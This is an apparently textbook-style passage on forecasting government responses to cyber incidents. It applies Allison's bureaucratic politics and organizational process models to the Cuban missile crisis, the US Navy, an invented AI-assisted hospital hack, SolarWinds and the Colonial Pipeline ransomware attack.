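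A player's stakes are whatever they may win or lose, including the national interest as they see it, their agency's programs and their own career. Power is the ability to affect the outcome. In Allison's account, it combines advantages such as legal authority and expertise, the skill and will to use them, and other players' opinion of both. Players choose their fights because those who fight and lose look weaker next time.

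An action channel is the regular process a government uses to make a particular kind of decision. It determines who takes part, when they join and who carries out the result. If officials treat an intrusion as a crime, prosecutors at the Justice Department have the main say. If they decide to punish a foreign group financially, the matter moves to the Treasury. When officials argue on the first day about what kind of incident this is, they may therefore also be arguing about who will run the response.

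Officials rarely have time to study the whole problem. Each faces a deadline on one piece of it while handling many other issues. Those who sound unsure tend to lose arguments to those who sound certain, so officials who privately think a choice is close argue as if it were obvious. Forecasters should therefore give less weight to how confident officials sound in the press.

The outcome may be one player's victory, a compromise or a muddle. Allison argues that an analyst should not assume anyone intended it.

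### The blockade of Cuba

On the morning of October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that photographs showed Soviet missiles in Cuba. Congressional elections were three weeks away, and Republicans had been attacking his Cuba policy as weak. He had publicly denied that the Soviet Union had offensive missiles there and had promised to act if it sent any. In Allison's account, his first reaction was "He can't do that to me!" Doing nothing, or only protesting, would not solve the problem as he saw it.

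His advisers saw different problems.

| Adviser | First view | Standing with Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara, Defense | The missiles changed little, so avoid a crisis | Very high; his department would carry out any military option |
| Robert Kennedy, Attorney General | Find an alternative to a surprise air strike | The president's brother and closest confidant |
| Theodore Sorensen, special counsel | Respond strongly, but avoid disaster | Very close; he drafted the president's policy statements |
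| John McCone, CIA | Strike from the air now | He had warned of missiles in August and met a cold reception |
| The military chiefs | Bomb, then remove Castro | Weakened by bad advice before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 |

Kennedy and most of the group began by favoring an air strike on the missiles alone. On Wednesday he flew to Connecticut for a campaign event so the Soviets would not suspect anything, and his brother Robert informally led the discussion. By then McNamara had seen that the president would insist on a strong response, and he argued for a blockade as the least dangerous one. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen sided with him. They met the president at the airport that evening, and Sorensen gave him a four-page memorandum on where the group agreed and disagreed.

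The main argument against the air strike was that the Air Force could not guarantee it would destroy every missile. The Air Force classed the missiles as mobile in its manuals, and its plan, written to support an invasion, called for about 500 flights against many targets. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take about six days, which made a limited strike look more practical. By then Kennedy had already chosen a blockade. He told the group on Thursday evening that he leaned toward it, and he formally settled on it on Saturday, together with a demand that the Soviets remove the missiles.

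Allison concluded that the blockade came from a combination of Kennedy's need to act, a coalition of the men he trusted most, his distance from those who wanted a strike, and a mistaken piece of information. Allison thought the air strike might have won if any of these had been missing.

The same case gives a rare measure of how much delay a turf conflict can cause. On October 4 a committee approved a spy flight over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles took place on October 14. Allison blamed the ten-day delay on a dispute between the CIA and the Air Force over who should fly. But Krasner points out that a plane set out on October 9 and turned back with engine trouble, and that bad weather then caused further delay. The dispute therefore accounts for five days at most. When two agencies are quarreling and an action runs late, it makes sense to check for more ordinary causes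 before blaming the quarrel for the whole delay.

### Building a table of players

To use the model, a forecaster first writes down the decision in question, such as whether to issue a public warning this week. The forecaster then lists everyone who can make, block or delay that decision and fills in five facts about each:

- **Legal authority** comes from statutes and directives. The most useful fact is whether the player can act without anyone's consent.
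- **Budget interest** comes from budget requests and hearings, especially any request now before Congress that the incident could help or hurt.
- **Access to the president** depends partly on the job and partly on the person. Reports of who attends small meetings are better evidence than an organization chart.
- **Information held** means what this player knows that the others do not.
- **Blame feared** is often easiest to guess from the last failure for which Congress or the press attacked the agency.

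Suppose that in an invented country, intruders use a frontier model to break into several hospitals through a flaw in scheduling software. Officials must decide when to warn the public and whether to name the model.

| Player | Legal authority | Budget interest | Access to the president | Information held | Blame feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Protection Office | Can publish warnings alone | Wants a larger warning service | Rare, through a minister | The hospitals' reports | More hospitals hit while it kept quiet |
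| National Detective Service | Can investigate and ask courts for secrecy | Wants a new cyber squad | Its director visits weekly | Addresses of the intruders' servers | Suspects escaping after a leak |
| Signals Office | Can keep its own reports secret | Secure | Daily briefing | A secret source that points to a foreign group | Losing the source |
| Ministry of Industry | None over the response | Wants grants for AI companies | The minister is an old friend | Logs that the model's developer shared voluntarily | Developers refusing to share again |

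Disputes are most likely when one agency wants to do something that another fears being blamed for. Here the Network Protection Office wants to publish quickly, and the Detective Service fears that publicity will help the suspects escape. The Ministry of Industry is likely to resist naming the model. A dispute over who leads is less likely, because only one agency has the job of publishing warnings.

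The forecaster looks for the likely winner by asking what happens if nobody takes the dispute to the president. An agency that can act alone has the advantage, because the others have to find a way to stop it. The Network Protection Office can publish what the hospitals told it, but not what the other agencies keep to themselves. If someone does appeal, access to the president also matters. The minister might well appeal over the model's name, which matters a great deal to the ministry and only a little to anyone else.

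The forecast is a warning by the third day that describes the flaw and its fix but leaves out the server addresses, the foreign group and the name of the model. None of the participants wanted exactly this warning. The prediction that it will omit the model's name is the least certain, since a single leak to a reporter could undo it. If the law required the Detective Service to approve the text, the warning would probably come out several days later.

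A table of players goes out of date faster than a list of procedures, because it changes whenever someone resigns or loses favor. One person can also appear in two rows, as Jay Clayton would in late 2026.

### Can the president simply decide?

Krasner mainly objects that Allison treats the president as one bargainer among many, even though the president chooses most of the others. Presidents appoint agency heads who share their values, and they can dismiss those they appoint. They also influence budgets and decide who gets a hearing. Robert Kennedy took part in the missile crisis deliberations because his brother wanted him there, not because he was Attorney General. On October 27, after a missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, the president's advisers decided to bomb a missile base in reply, but he overruled them.

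Krasner also doubts that officials' jobs predict their opinions. In the 1962 missile crisis the military chiefs urged force, but McNamara, who ran the same department, was among the most cautious. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense advocated diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military. Krasner argues that the important choice in the missile crisis was to reject a purely diplomatic answer, and that President Kennedy made it because of his own values. Robert Kennedy gave this view some support when he said that if any of six of the fourteen advisers had been president, the world might have blown up.

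Robert Art made similar objections in 1973. He noted that a split among senior advisers gives a president more freedom to choose, and that advisers often agree anyway. In 1950, none of President Truman's main advisers opposed using force in Korea once they had concluded that nothing less would work. But Art expected agencies to get their way on "institutional bread and butter issues", such as budgets and equipment, when neither the president nor the relevant members of Congress cared much.

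Krasner likewise accepted that agencies can decide matters a president ignores, and thought Allison more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they make them. Research on the armed services in the 1991 Gulf War supports this view. Presidents had most influence over the agenda and the final choice, while agency politics better explained which options mid-level officials drafted and how the services' budgets changed after the war.

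Much of a cyber response is work that presidents leave to others. A president may well decide whether to retaliate against a foreign government, but is unlikely to decide which agency collects a hospital's server logs.

### A test on the US Navy

In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, Rhodes (1994) tested the model on the US Navy, where it should work best. The Navy has three rival communities of officers: aviators, submariners and those who serve on surface ships. Its top officer, the chief of naval operations, comes from one of them and has great influence over what the Navy buys. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who became chief in 1970, wrote in his memoirs that chiefs favored their own community, and that he had corrected his three predecessors' emphasis on aircraft.

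Rhodes looked at three outcomes over roughly four decades: the share of the Navy's procurement budget that went to aircraft, the share of new ship tonnage that went to each type of ship, and changes in the makeup of the fleet. The budget figures covered fiscal years 1956 to 1988. Rhodes used regressions to estimate whether each outcome differed when the chief was an aviator or a submariner, allowing for wartime and, in the spending figures, for long-term trends. Because a new chief takes office in the summer, Rhodes matched each one with the budget that went to Congress the following winter.

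The chief's community did not predict what the Navy bought. Aircraft received a slowly falling share of the budget whoever was in charge. Their share averaged 34.5 percent under Zumwalt and 35.5 percent under his three predecessors, a difference well within normal variation, and it was lower under his immediate predecessor than under him. The Navy did not build more submarines under submariners. New surface warships got a smaller share under submariners, but Rhodes attributed this to war and a long decline. No submariner held the post between 1947 and 1982, so there were few years of submariner leadership to judge from.

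Rhodes found that shared ideas explained the changes better. Officers from all three communities had absorbed an American naval tradition that owed much to Alfred Thayer Mahan, a nineteenth-century strategist who stressed battles between great fleets. If most officials think of a frontier AI cyber incident as ordinary hacking, they may likewise agree on the response, whichever agency they work for.

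The result weakens the idea that jobs predict outcomes more than the idea that officials favor their own side. John Lehman, Navy secretary in the 1980s, described how a submariner chief arranged for 80 percent of eligible submariners to make captain, against about half of the other officers. The three communities may well have bargained their way to a stable split, as defenders can argue, but a forecaster who expected the chief's community to gain would still have been wrong. With 33 budgets and only a handful of chiefs, the test could have missed a small effect, although it should have picked up the large one that Zumwalt described.

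### When to trust the model

Defenders have given up the strict version of the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit." The 1999 edition of Allison's book says only that a person's job strongly influences their views, alongside national, domestic and personal interests. Critics reply that with so many influences, nobody can know in advance which will matter most.

Sometimes officials' jobs are enough to predict most of their views. In April 1980, President Carter's advisers debated a military rescue of the American hostages in Iran. The Secretary of Defense, the top general and the head of the CIA supported it, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who was responsible for diplomacy, opposed it. Carter approved the mission at a meeting while Vance was on vacation. Vance objected on his return, failed to change the decision, and resigned. His absence probably mattered less than Carter's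 own wish to act.

Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, proposes three conditions for using the bureaucratic politics model: a group makes the decision, no member can settle it alone, and the members disagree. Hoyt thinks the Cuban missile crisis fails the first two because Kennedy listened to his advisers but decided by himself. On this view, Allison tested the model on an unsuitable case.

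A forecaster can check all three conditions before an incident. The first two describe the Cyber Unified Coordination Group well, since it brings agencies together without commanding them. The model is less reliable when a president is personally engaged, when appointees put loyalty to the president ahead of their agencies, or when the main players already agree. In the first two cases, what the president has said and done about similar problems is a better starting point.

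Disagreement is also weaker evidence of a turf conflict than it looks. Two officials may disagree about a public warning because they have different goals, or because one thinks it will help victims and the other thinks it will help attackers. New evidence could settle a disagreement about the warning's effects within hours, but would do little to resolve one about goals.

### Using the two models together

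The organizational process model bases its predictions on what agencies have done before, whoever runs them. The bureaucratic politics model predicts who will object, what a compromise may leave out and who will lead. Its predictions change when a new official arrives, even if every procedure stays the same. Allison and Halperin combined the two models in a 1972 paper, treating routines as limits on what the bargainers could obtain.

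The models can disagree. Suppose the Network Protection Office's last five warnings each came out two days after the first report. Its record points to day two, but the table of players suggests that detectives will ask for a delay. The forecaster should find out who must agree:

1. If one official can act alone under a written procedure, rely mainly on the agency's record.
2. If several agencies must approve, or the procedure leaves a choice to senior officials, rely mainly on the table of players.
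3. If the president has taken up the question personally, give most weight to what the president wants.
4. Once someone has made the decision, go back to procedures to predict how agencies will carry it out.

In the invented case, the Office can publish alone, so the forecaster might give a 70 percent chance to a warning by day two and most of the rest to the following week. If the detectives had to approve the text, the forecaster could easily reverse those figures. If it is unclear who must approve the warning, a range that covers both predictions is more honest than a date halfway between them, which neither model supports.

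The last rule matters because winning the argument does not give officials control over what happens next. After Kennedy chose the blockade, McNamara went to the Navy's command center and asked Admiral George Anderson what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. By one account, Anderson waved the Navy's book of regulations at him and shouted, "It's all in there."

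## What SolarWinds shows about a hidden intrusion

In 2020, Russian intelligence officers got into the networks of nine US federal agencies, in part through a routine software update. No agency recognized the campaign until a private company uncovered it in December. The government's response is one of the best-documented uses of Directive 41, so it is a good first test of the two models.

### The tampered update

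SolarWinds is a Texas company that makes Orion, software for monitoring and managing networks. The intruders were inside the company as early as January 2019, according to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*. In February 2020 they hid a backdoor (a secret way in) in a new version of Orion while SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds signed the tampered updates as genuine and posted them on its website from March to May. Security specialists call this a supply chain attack because customers let the intruder in by installing something from a supplier they trust.

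The backdoor was hard to notice. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains that it lay dormant for up to two weeks, checked for security tools, and then disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic to SolarWinds. The intruders also worked mostly from internet addresses in the victim's own country.

The Justice Department nearly uncovered the campaign that spring. WIRED reported in 2023 that in late May 2020 the department noticed a server with a trial copy of Orion contacting an unfamiliar system. It brought in Mandiant, the investigations arm of the security firm FireEye, and asked SolarWinds for help, but SolarWinds' engineers found no flaw in their code. The exchanges stopped in July with the cause still unknown, and the department bought Orion a month later. The security firms Volexity and Palo Alto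 Networks also traced suspicious activity to Orion servers that year without finding the cause. Each group of investigators knew of only one suspicious server, and SolarWinds was the only company that had heard from more than one group.

In November, FireEye discovered that intruders had broken into its network. A routine alert had led an analyst to notice a phone with no number added to an employee's account. The firm took about ten investigators off other work, and its chief executive contacted the NSA the day after he learned of the breach. In December the team traced the intruders to the firm's Orion server, took the software apart and found the backdoor within about a day.

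FireEye had some advantages over the federal agencies. It was both victim and investigator, so its staff could search the whole network without asking anyone's permission, and its reputation depended on finding out what had happened. It was also lucky that the intruders set off an alert.

### The response, day by day

FireEye announced on December 8 that intruders had stolen some of its tools. It publicly described the Orion backdoor on Sunday, December 13, and the official response began the same day.

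| Date | Days after disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 13, 2020 | 0 | CISA orders civilian agencies to disconnect Orion; the NSC staff set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group |
| December 14 | 1 | SolarWinds gives investors its first estimate of affected customers |
| December 16 | 3 | The FBI, CISA and ODNI announce the group |
| December 18 | 5 | CISA shortens its list of affected Orion versions |
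| January 5, 2021 | 23 | The group calls the intruders "likely Russian in origin" |
| February 17 | 66 | The White House counts nine breached agencies |
| April 15 | 123 | The White House names Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and announces sanctions |

CISA's order, *ED 21-01*, gave agencies until noon on Monday to report that they had disconnected or shut down the SolarWinds software. No fix existed yet, and CISA knew of no other protection. In his Senate testimony, *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, CISA's acting director Wales (2021) said that every civilian agency that reported an affected version had taken it offline within 72 hours.

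CISA then revised its instructions on December 18, December 30 and January 6. The January version let many agencies use Orion again if they installed a release that the NSA had checked. The first order was therefore a poor guide to what agencies had to do a month later.

The FBI, CISA and ODNI divided the work as Directive 41 prescribes, according to a joint statement that Marañon (2020) reprinted in *Document*. The NSA supported all three and advised the Pentagon and other owners of national security systems.

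Wales said the coordination group formed on December 13, but the public first heard of it on December 16. CISA dates its order to December 13, while CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021) gives December 14. A forecast question should specify whether it refers to the day a group forms or the day the agencies announce it.

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021), the Treasury on April 15 sanctioned six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking, and the United States expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission. The same package also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election and for its occupation of Crimea.

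### How many victims

Much confusion about SolarWinds comes from mixing up the number of organizations exposed with the number compromised. Wales called an organization "exposed" if it had received the tampered software and "compromised" if the intruders had then used the backdoor to move into its network.

The figure for exposed organizations came from SolarWinds. In a December 14 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted by Krebs on Security (2020), the company said that about 33,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 may have installed the tampered version. Federal officials repeated the upper limit as "approximately" or "nearly" 18,000. The White House later wrote that the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems, but did not explain why its figure was different.

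The government had to count the compromised organizations itself, which took longer. The coordination group reported "fewer than ten" federal agencies on January 5. On February 17, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, put the count at nine agencies and about 100 companies (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). Wales confirmed the nine agencies in March. The intruders had therefore gone further into well under one percent of the exposed organizations.

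Even these figures leave out some victims. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert to network defenders, described related intrusions at places where investigators had found no affected copy of Orion. Some victims had lost control of their Microsoft email accounts before the tampered update existed, and in March 2021 Wales still did not know how the intruders had got in.

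### What each agency could see

CISA's main sensors, called EINSTEIN, monitor traffic where civilian agencies' networks meet the internet. According to CISA, one part records which systems connect to each other and another detects known signatures of past attacks. In 2020 nobody had a signature for the Orion backdoor. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) explained that the system was not designed to detect an unknown threat. CISA also had a tool that used machine learning to detect suspicious traffic, but it also missed the intrusion.

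Once investigators knew what to look for, CISA could search EINSTEIN's old connection records for agencies that had contacted the intruders' servers. But EINSTEIN could not detect activity inside an agency's network or in its cloud email, which the intruders were reading.

CISA also agreed with Wyden that a simpler defense, a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from Orion servers, would have neutralized the backdoor, and it had seen victims whose firewalls blocked them this way. It had not required such firewalls because it thought dictating settings to many different agencies would be impractical. It also had no data on how many agencies had followed its longstanding advice to divide their networks into separate parts.

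The NSA looks mainly for threats abroad. Neuberger, a former head of its cybersecurity work, told reporters that the intruders launched the attack from inside the United States and that the intelligence agencies can see little of private companies' networks. She said that even on federal networks, "culture and authorities inhibit visibility" (Roll Call transcript, *Press Briefing*, 2021).

The FBI may have been closer to discovering the intrusion than it knew. A Justice Department spokesperson told WIRED that the FBI's criminal investigation of the May 2020 break-in had stayed open throughout. The department also said it had told CISA about the break-in at the time. The NSA learned of it only in January 2021, on a call among several agencies, and an NSA spokesperson expressed frustration at not hearing sooner.

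### GAO's review

GAO published its review of the response (GAO-22-104746) in January 2022. The review also covered a second campaign, in which hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security used flaws in Microsoft Exchange email servers in early 2021. According to SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*, auditors interviewed officials from CISA, the FBI, the Justice Department, ODNI, the NSA and the NSC. They also read incident reports from 24 major agencies and research by security companies.

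GAO's method is good for reconstructing events but weaker for judging performance. Jennifer Franks, who directed the work, told Federal News Network that GAO relied on data the agencies reported themselves and did not examine the technical evidence in depth. The review was mainly descriptive and made no new recommendations.

GAO's *Hacks Bring New Urgency to Moves by Congress and Agencies* (2022) summarizes the agencies' view that working with private companies made the response more efficient and that a central forum improved coordination. Franks agreed with an interviewer's suggestion that the agencies had avoided conflicting signals, and said it helped that victims heard "one voice". The NSC staff formed a second coordination group for the Exchange hack, and this group involved private companies more fully than earlier groups had. Officials said these contacts helped them see which servers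 still needed patches. Both groups dissolved in April 2021. By early 2022 the agencies had finished their work on Exchange but were still responding to SolarWinds.

The complaints were mainly about sharing information and collecting evidence. An ODNI official said sharing was slow because police, company and intelligence information had different secrecy levels. A senior technical official at CISA said data from law enforcement was hard to pass on. Staff exchanged much of this information by email, and both officials wanted a shared channel.

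The evidence problem came from missing logs, the records that computers keep of connections and logins. Agencies keep them for different lengths of time, and the intruders had been inside for months before anyone looked. Half of the 24 agencies said gaps in their logs or in what they could see of their networks had kept them from responding faster. At least six could not collect enough data to spot suspicious activity related to the Orion flaw, and only nine could say with confidence whether it had occurred. The intruders also breached nine agencies, but these may not be the same nine.

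As a result, the government could not fully establish what had happened. GAO warned that the intruders might still have hidden access to some networks. An agency that reports no sign of an intrusion may lack the records that would show one.

GAO also found that 19 agencies had not reported SolarWinds as a "major incident", the legal category that requires notice to Congress. Two had concluded that the intruders had not compromised any of their systems or data, but 16 gave no further explanation. The Pentagon did not report one either, although WIRED lists it among the infected agencies. The NSC staff set up a coordination group on the first day, so a forecaster who waited for a major-incident report before predicting such a group would have been wrong.

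### Sorting the findings

GAO did not sort its findings by type of failure, and some of them could fit more than one.

| Finding | Type of failure | Model that would have predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department treated the Orion traffic as a problem with one server | Procedure mismatch | Organizational process |
| The NSA heard about that case some seven months late | Coordination failure | Organizational process, in part |
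| EINSTEIN missed an attack with no known signature | Procedure mismatch | Organizational process |
| Secrecy rules slowed the sharing of information | Procedure mismatch | Organizational process |
| Agencies had no shared channel and used email | Coordination failure | Organizational process |
| Agencies lacked logs from the months before December | Procedure mismatch where they had followed their own retention rules; otherwise poor preparation | Organizational process |
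| Most agencies did not report a major incident | Unclear | Either |

The organizational process model fits the SolarWinds case well. EINSTEIN's weakness was public before the attack. Wyden's letter cited a December 2018 GAO report on CISA's efforts to catch traffic that signatures would miss, so a forecaster could have predicted the failure in 2019. The Justice Department's mistake is weaker evidence for the model. The model predicts that an agency will treat an odd server as an isolated problem, but most odd servers probably are isolated problems.

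None of the findings is clearly a turf conflict. The NSA's frustration might hint at one, but WIRED's account does not suggest that anyone withheld the Justice Department case to keep control of it. Agencies may also have avoided filing "major incident" reports for a political reason, because that label brings questions from Congress. Some agencies said the incident did not meet the official definition, and outsiders cannot tell whether fear of blame affected how they interpreted that definition.

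A forecaster using the bureaucratic politics model might have expected the FBI, CISA and the NSA to fight over who would lead. GAO found little sign of this, perhaps because Directive 41 had already assigned their roles and all three wanted the intruders out. Under Hoyt's conditions, the model should not apply when the participants agree. But GAO's evidence came largely from the agencies that coordinated the response, and they had little reason to tell auditors about any quarrels.

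Questions about leadership did arise at higher levels. The Washington Times (2021) cited two senators as saying that the new administration had named Neuberger to lead the response in February 2021. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (HSGAC) describes a hearing at which Senator Rob Portman pressed Wales on who was ultimately accountable for federal cybersecurity. Wales replied that by law each agency head is responsible for their own agency's systems. Portman interjected that they had failed. This dispute was about how Congress had divided responsibility, and it does not show that agencies were competing for it.

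Neither model would have predicted when the intrusion would be discovered, or that FireEye would discover it. The first move depended on FireEye, a private company, noticing an odd phone and choosing to publish what it found. A forecaster in October 2020 could reasonably have said how CISA would respond to such a disclosure, but not whether there would be one that year.

The timing of the April announcement is also hard to explain. In February, Neuberger said the intelligence agencies were still studying who was responsible, so the government may have been waiting for more evidence. But the White House named the SVR on the same day it announced penalties for several other Russian actions, which suggests the date also depended on a wider policy toward Russia. For a decision like this, the president's aims are probably a better guide than either model.

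### What a forecaster can carry forward

As with SolarWinds, a private company may well be the first to recognize a hidden intrusion into federal networks, so the forecast should start from public disclosure. The ten-day rule for emergency directives fits SolarWinds too, since CISA issued its directive on the day of disclosure. But that was more than six months after the Justice Department says it told CISA about the suspicious server. In a similar incident, CISA will probably revise its first order within a week or two.

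The first victim count is likely to come from the software's maker and to cover all exposed organizations, far more than the intruders entered. Officials may need two months to settle on how many were entered. They could take a few weeks to make a hedged statement about who was responsible, and several months to formally assign blame and impose sanctions.

Some agencies will also be unable to say whether intruders got in. The share that reported gaps in 2021, about half, is a reasonable starting point but probably too high for today. The White House began a three-year push for better logging after SolarWinds, and Congress gave CISA $650 million, which CISA planned to spend partly on detecting intruders inside agencies' networks. A forecaster should look for recent inspectors' reports before using the old figure.

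All of these predictions rest on one spying operation. The intruders wanted to read email, and public services kept running, so officials could spend weeks investigating without pressure to restore a hospital or a power grid. The Exchange response adds little independent evidence, because many of the same agencies handled it only weeks later through the same kind of coordinating group.

The timing was also unusual, because the disclosure came 38 days before a new president took office, while an acting director was running CISA. The outgoing White House began the response, and the incoming one chose the punishment. The routines carried over between administrations, so they are the safer part of the case to generalize from. The four months before the sanctions may reflect the change of president more than the time such decisions usually take.

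## What Colonial Pipeline shows about a public disruption

In May 2021, while agencies were still working on SolarWinds, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. Within days, drivers in the Southeast were queuing for gasoline. The case shows how the same government behaves when the public feels the damage, which it had not with SolarWinds.

### Six days without a pipeline

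Colonial Pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to the New York area. *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline*, from the Energy Department's statistics office (EIA), describes a system of about 5,500 miles that can move 2.5 million barrels a day. That is nearly half the fuel the East Coast uses.

The attackers used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), Colonial's chief executive told Congress that an employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 a.m. on Friday, May 7. A supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 staff had shut down every line.

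Colonial Pipeline shut down the fuel supply as a precaution. Its investigators later found no sign that the intruders had reached the systems that control the pipeline, but nobody knew that on the first day. When forecasting a disruption, it therefore helps to consider what the victim would shut down as well as what the attacker could reach.

The dates below come mainly from Blount, White House statements and the Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident*.

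| Date (2021) | Days after the attack | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 7 | 0 | Colonial shuts the pipeline and calls the FBI; the White House convenes agencies that night |
| May 8 | 1 | Aides brief President Biden; Colonial pays the ransom |
| May 9 | 2 | The Transportation Department lets fuel truck drivers work longer hours |
| May 10 | 3 | The FBI publishes a technical alert; the White House presents the Energy Department as the lead agency |
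| May 11 | 4 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relaxes fuel rules; CISA and the FBI publish a joint advisory |
| May 12 | 5 | Colonial restarts the pipeline at about 5 p.m.; DHS grants a shipping waiver |
| May 13 | 6 | Colonial is again delivering to all its markets |
| May 28 | 21 | First mandatory security directive for pipelines |
| June 7 | 31 | The Justice Department announces that it has seized part of the ransom |
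| July 20 | 74 | Second security directive |

On Monday, May 10, a White House official said there was no supply shortage. By Wednesday drivers were panic buying, and some were filling garbage bags with gasoline. Senator Josh Hawley said at a Senate hearing in June that nearly 16,000 stations had run dry. Hart Energy reported that shortages were easing only slowly on May 16, four days after the pipeline restarted.

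Colonial paid about 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. Blount made the decision without asking the government and before he knew how much of the network was locked. The unlocking tool worked imperfectly and the company had good backups, so it is unclear how much the payment sped up the restart. Investigators traced the payment through bitcoin's public ledger, and the Department of Justice seized 63.7 bitcoin, about 85 percent of the coins. They were worth only $2.3 million because the price had fallen.

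### Why it mattered whom Colonial called

Colonial treated the attack as a crime, so it called the FBI's Atlanta office that morning. Atlanta brought in agents in California who specialized in DarkSide, the group behind the ransomware. DarkSide supplied its software to other criminals for a share of the proceeds, and the FBI had been investigating it since October 2020. The FBI also told Colonial that it would bring in CISA, and the three spoke soon after noon. In the record of the June hearing, Blount explained that his staff had many agencies to notify and knew CISA would be on that call (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

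The early call probably helped the investigators. Lisa Monaco, by then deputy attorney general, thanked Colonial for it when she announced the seizure.

CISA was in a weaker position. On May 11, Wales told senators that the agency was still waiting for technical details, according to CyberScoop's *Colonial Pipeline didn't tell CISA about ransomware incident*. He also said he did not think Colonial would have contacted CISA if the FBI had not. Breaking Defense's *CISA Lacks Key Data on Colonial Hack* (2021) noted that CISA often uses such details to warn other companies.

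Because the case began as a criminal investigation, the FBI had a say in what others could publish. Blount told senators that CISA's notices contained the evidence "the FBI was comfortable seeing released". On May 10, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), Neuberger declined to discuss whether the software could have spread to the pipeline's controls, because the details were part of the investigation.

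Still, the four-day wait is weaker evidence of a coordination failure than it looks. Wales called it unsurprising so early in a recovery, and Blount said a company needs days to see into its locked systems, so some of what CISA wanted may not have existed yet. The FBI's alert on day three had already given other companies technical signs to look for. Blount also disputed Wales's remark, saying Colonial would have called CISA itself. CISA stood to gain from a law requiring companies to report incidents, and by June the committee's chairman was working on one.

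The FBI is a sensible initial guess for which agency will hear about a ransomware attack first, since extortion is plainly a crime. A forecast that makes this guess should also allow for CISA's detailed warnings to come after the FBI's or jointly with them.

### Why the Energy Department led

The White House said it learned of the attack on Friday evening, hours after the FBI and CISA did. On Monday Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the president's homeland security adviser, described the Energy Department as the lead agency for the incident. Under Directive 41 alone, the FBI and CISA would have been expected to lead. The FBI did its part, but CISA had little to lead because Colonial had hired Mandiant and had not asked the government for help with its computers. The remaining problem was a possible fuel shortage, which was closest to the Energy Department's ordinary work.

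Both models help explain this. The department had an emergency organization it could activate and analysts who already tracked fuel supplies, as the organizational process model would predict. In the bureaucratic politics model, how officials define a problem determines who takes part. According to the White House fact sheet *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort* (May 11, 2021), the response focused on energy supply, and the group handling it included Transportation, the EPA, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the White House budget office. None of these had a leading role in the SolarWinds response.

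Colonial's executives spoke to the Energy Department several times a day and briefed the other agencies through it. Blount told Congress that this single channel saved his managers time, and he recommended one for future attacks. He had reason to be polite about the agencies because he was facing new regulation, but his claim is plausible, since the alternative was a separate call with each regulator.

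The White House called its Colonial Pipeline group an "interagency response group" rather than a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. A forecaster who predicted that agencies would form a joint group within a day would have been right, but could have been marked wrong on a question that asked for the formal body by name.

### The waivers

The fastest visible part of the response was a series of waivers, or temporary exemptions from rules. Agencies regularly issue the same waivers when a hurricane cuts off fuel, so their staff knew the forms, the legal tests and the people to consult.

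| What the waiver allowed | Days after the attack | Who took part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Longer hours for drivers carrying fuel, at first in 17 states and Washington, D.C. | 2 | Transportation |
| Gasoline that did not meet local limits on evaporation | 4 | EPA, with Energy |
| Fuel shipments between US ports on foreign ships | 5 | DHS, with Transportation, Energy and Defense |

The third waiver concerned the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between US ports for vessels built, owned and crewed by Americans. DHS can waive it only for national defense and only when no suitable American ship is available. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas explained at a White House briefing on May 11 that a company first has to request a waiver, and then the Transportation Department checks for American ships. His staff had started preparing on May 8. DHS approved one company's request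 on the night of May 12 and later granted a second.

Waivers that involved more departments came later. This fits the advice to record who owns each procedure, but the waivers may also have come in the order they were needed. The EPA had to find that fuel supplies were in extreme and unusual trouble, which would have been hard to argue on Sunday. Once the shortage was clear, the agency acted quickly. Its first waiver covered parts of three states and Washington for one week. By the next day it had added nine states and extended the waiver to May 31, according to S&P Global's *US 'stands ready' for shippers' Jones Act waiver requests* (2021).

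Other agencies used or offered to use powers they already had. The federal pipeline safety regulator told Colonial it would not penalize the company for using emergency staff who were not fully qualified, which made it easier to run some lines by hand. FERC was ready to order Colonial to send fuel to the neediest areas first if a shipper asked.

The waivers came quickly, but thousands of stations still ran dry. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm warned that suitable rail cars and deep-water ports might not be available, and said the pipeline was the best way to move the fuel. A forecaster could have confidently predicted the waivers from past hurricanes while expecting them to help only modestly before the pipeline restarted.

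### The pipeline security directives

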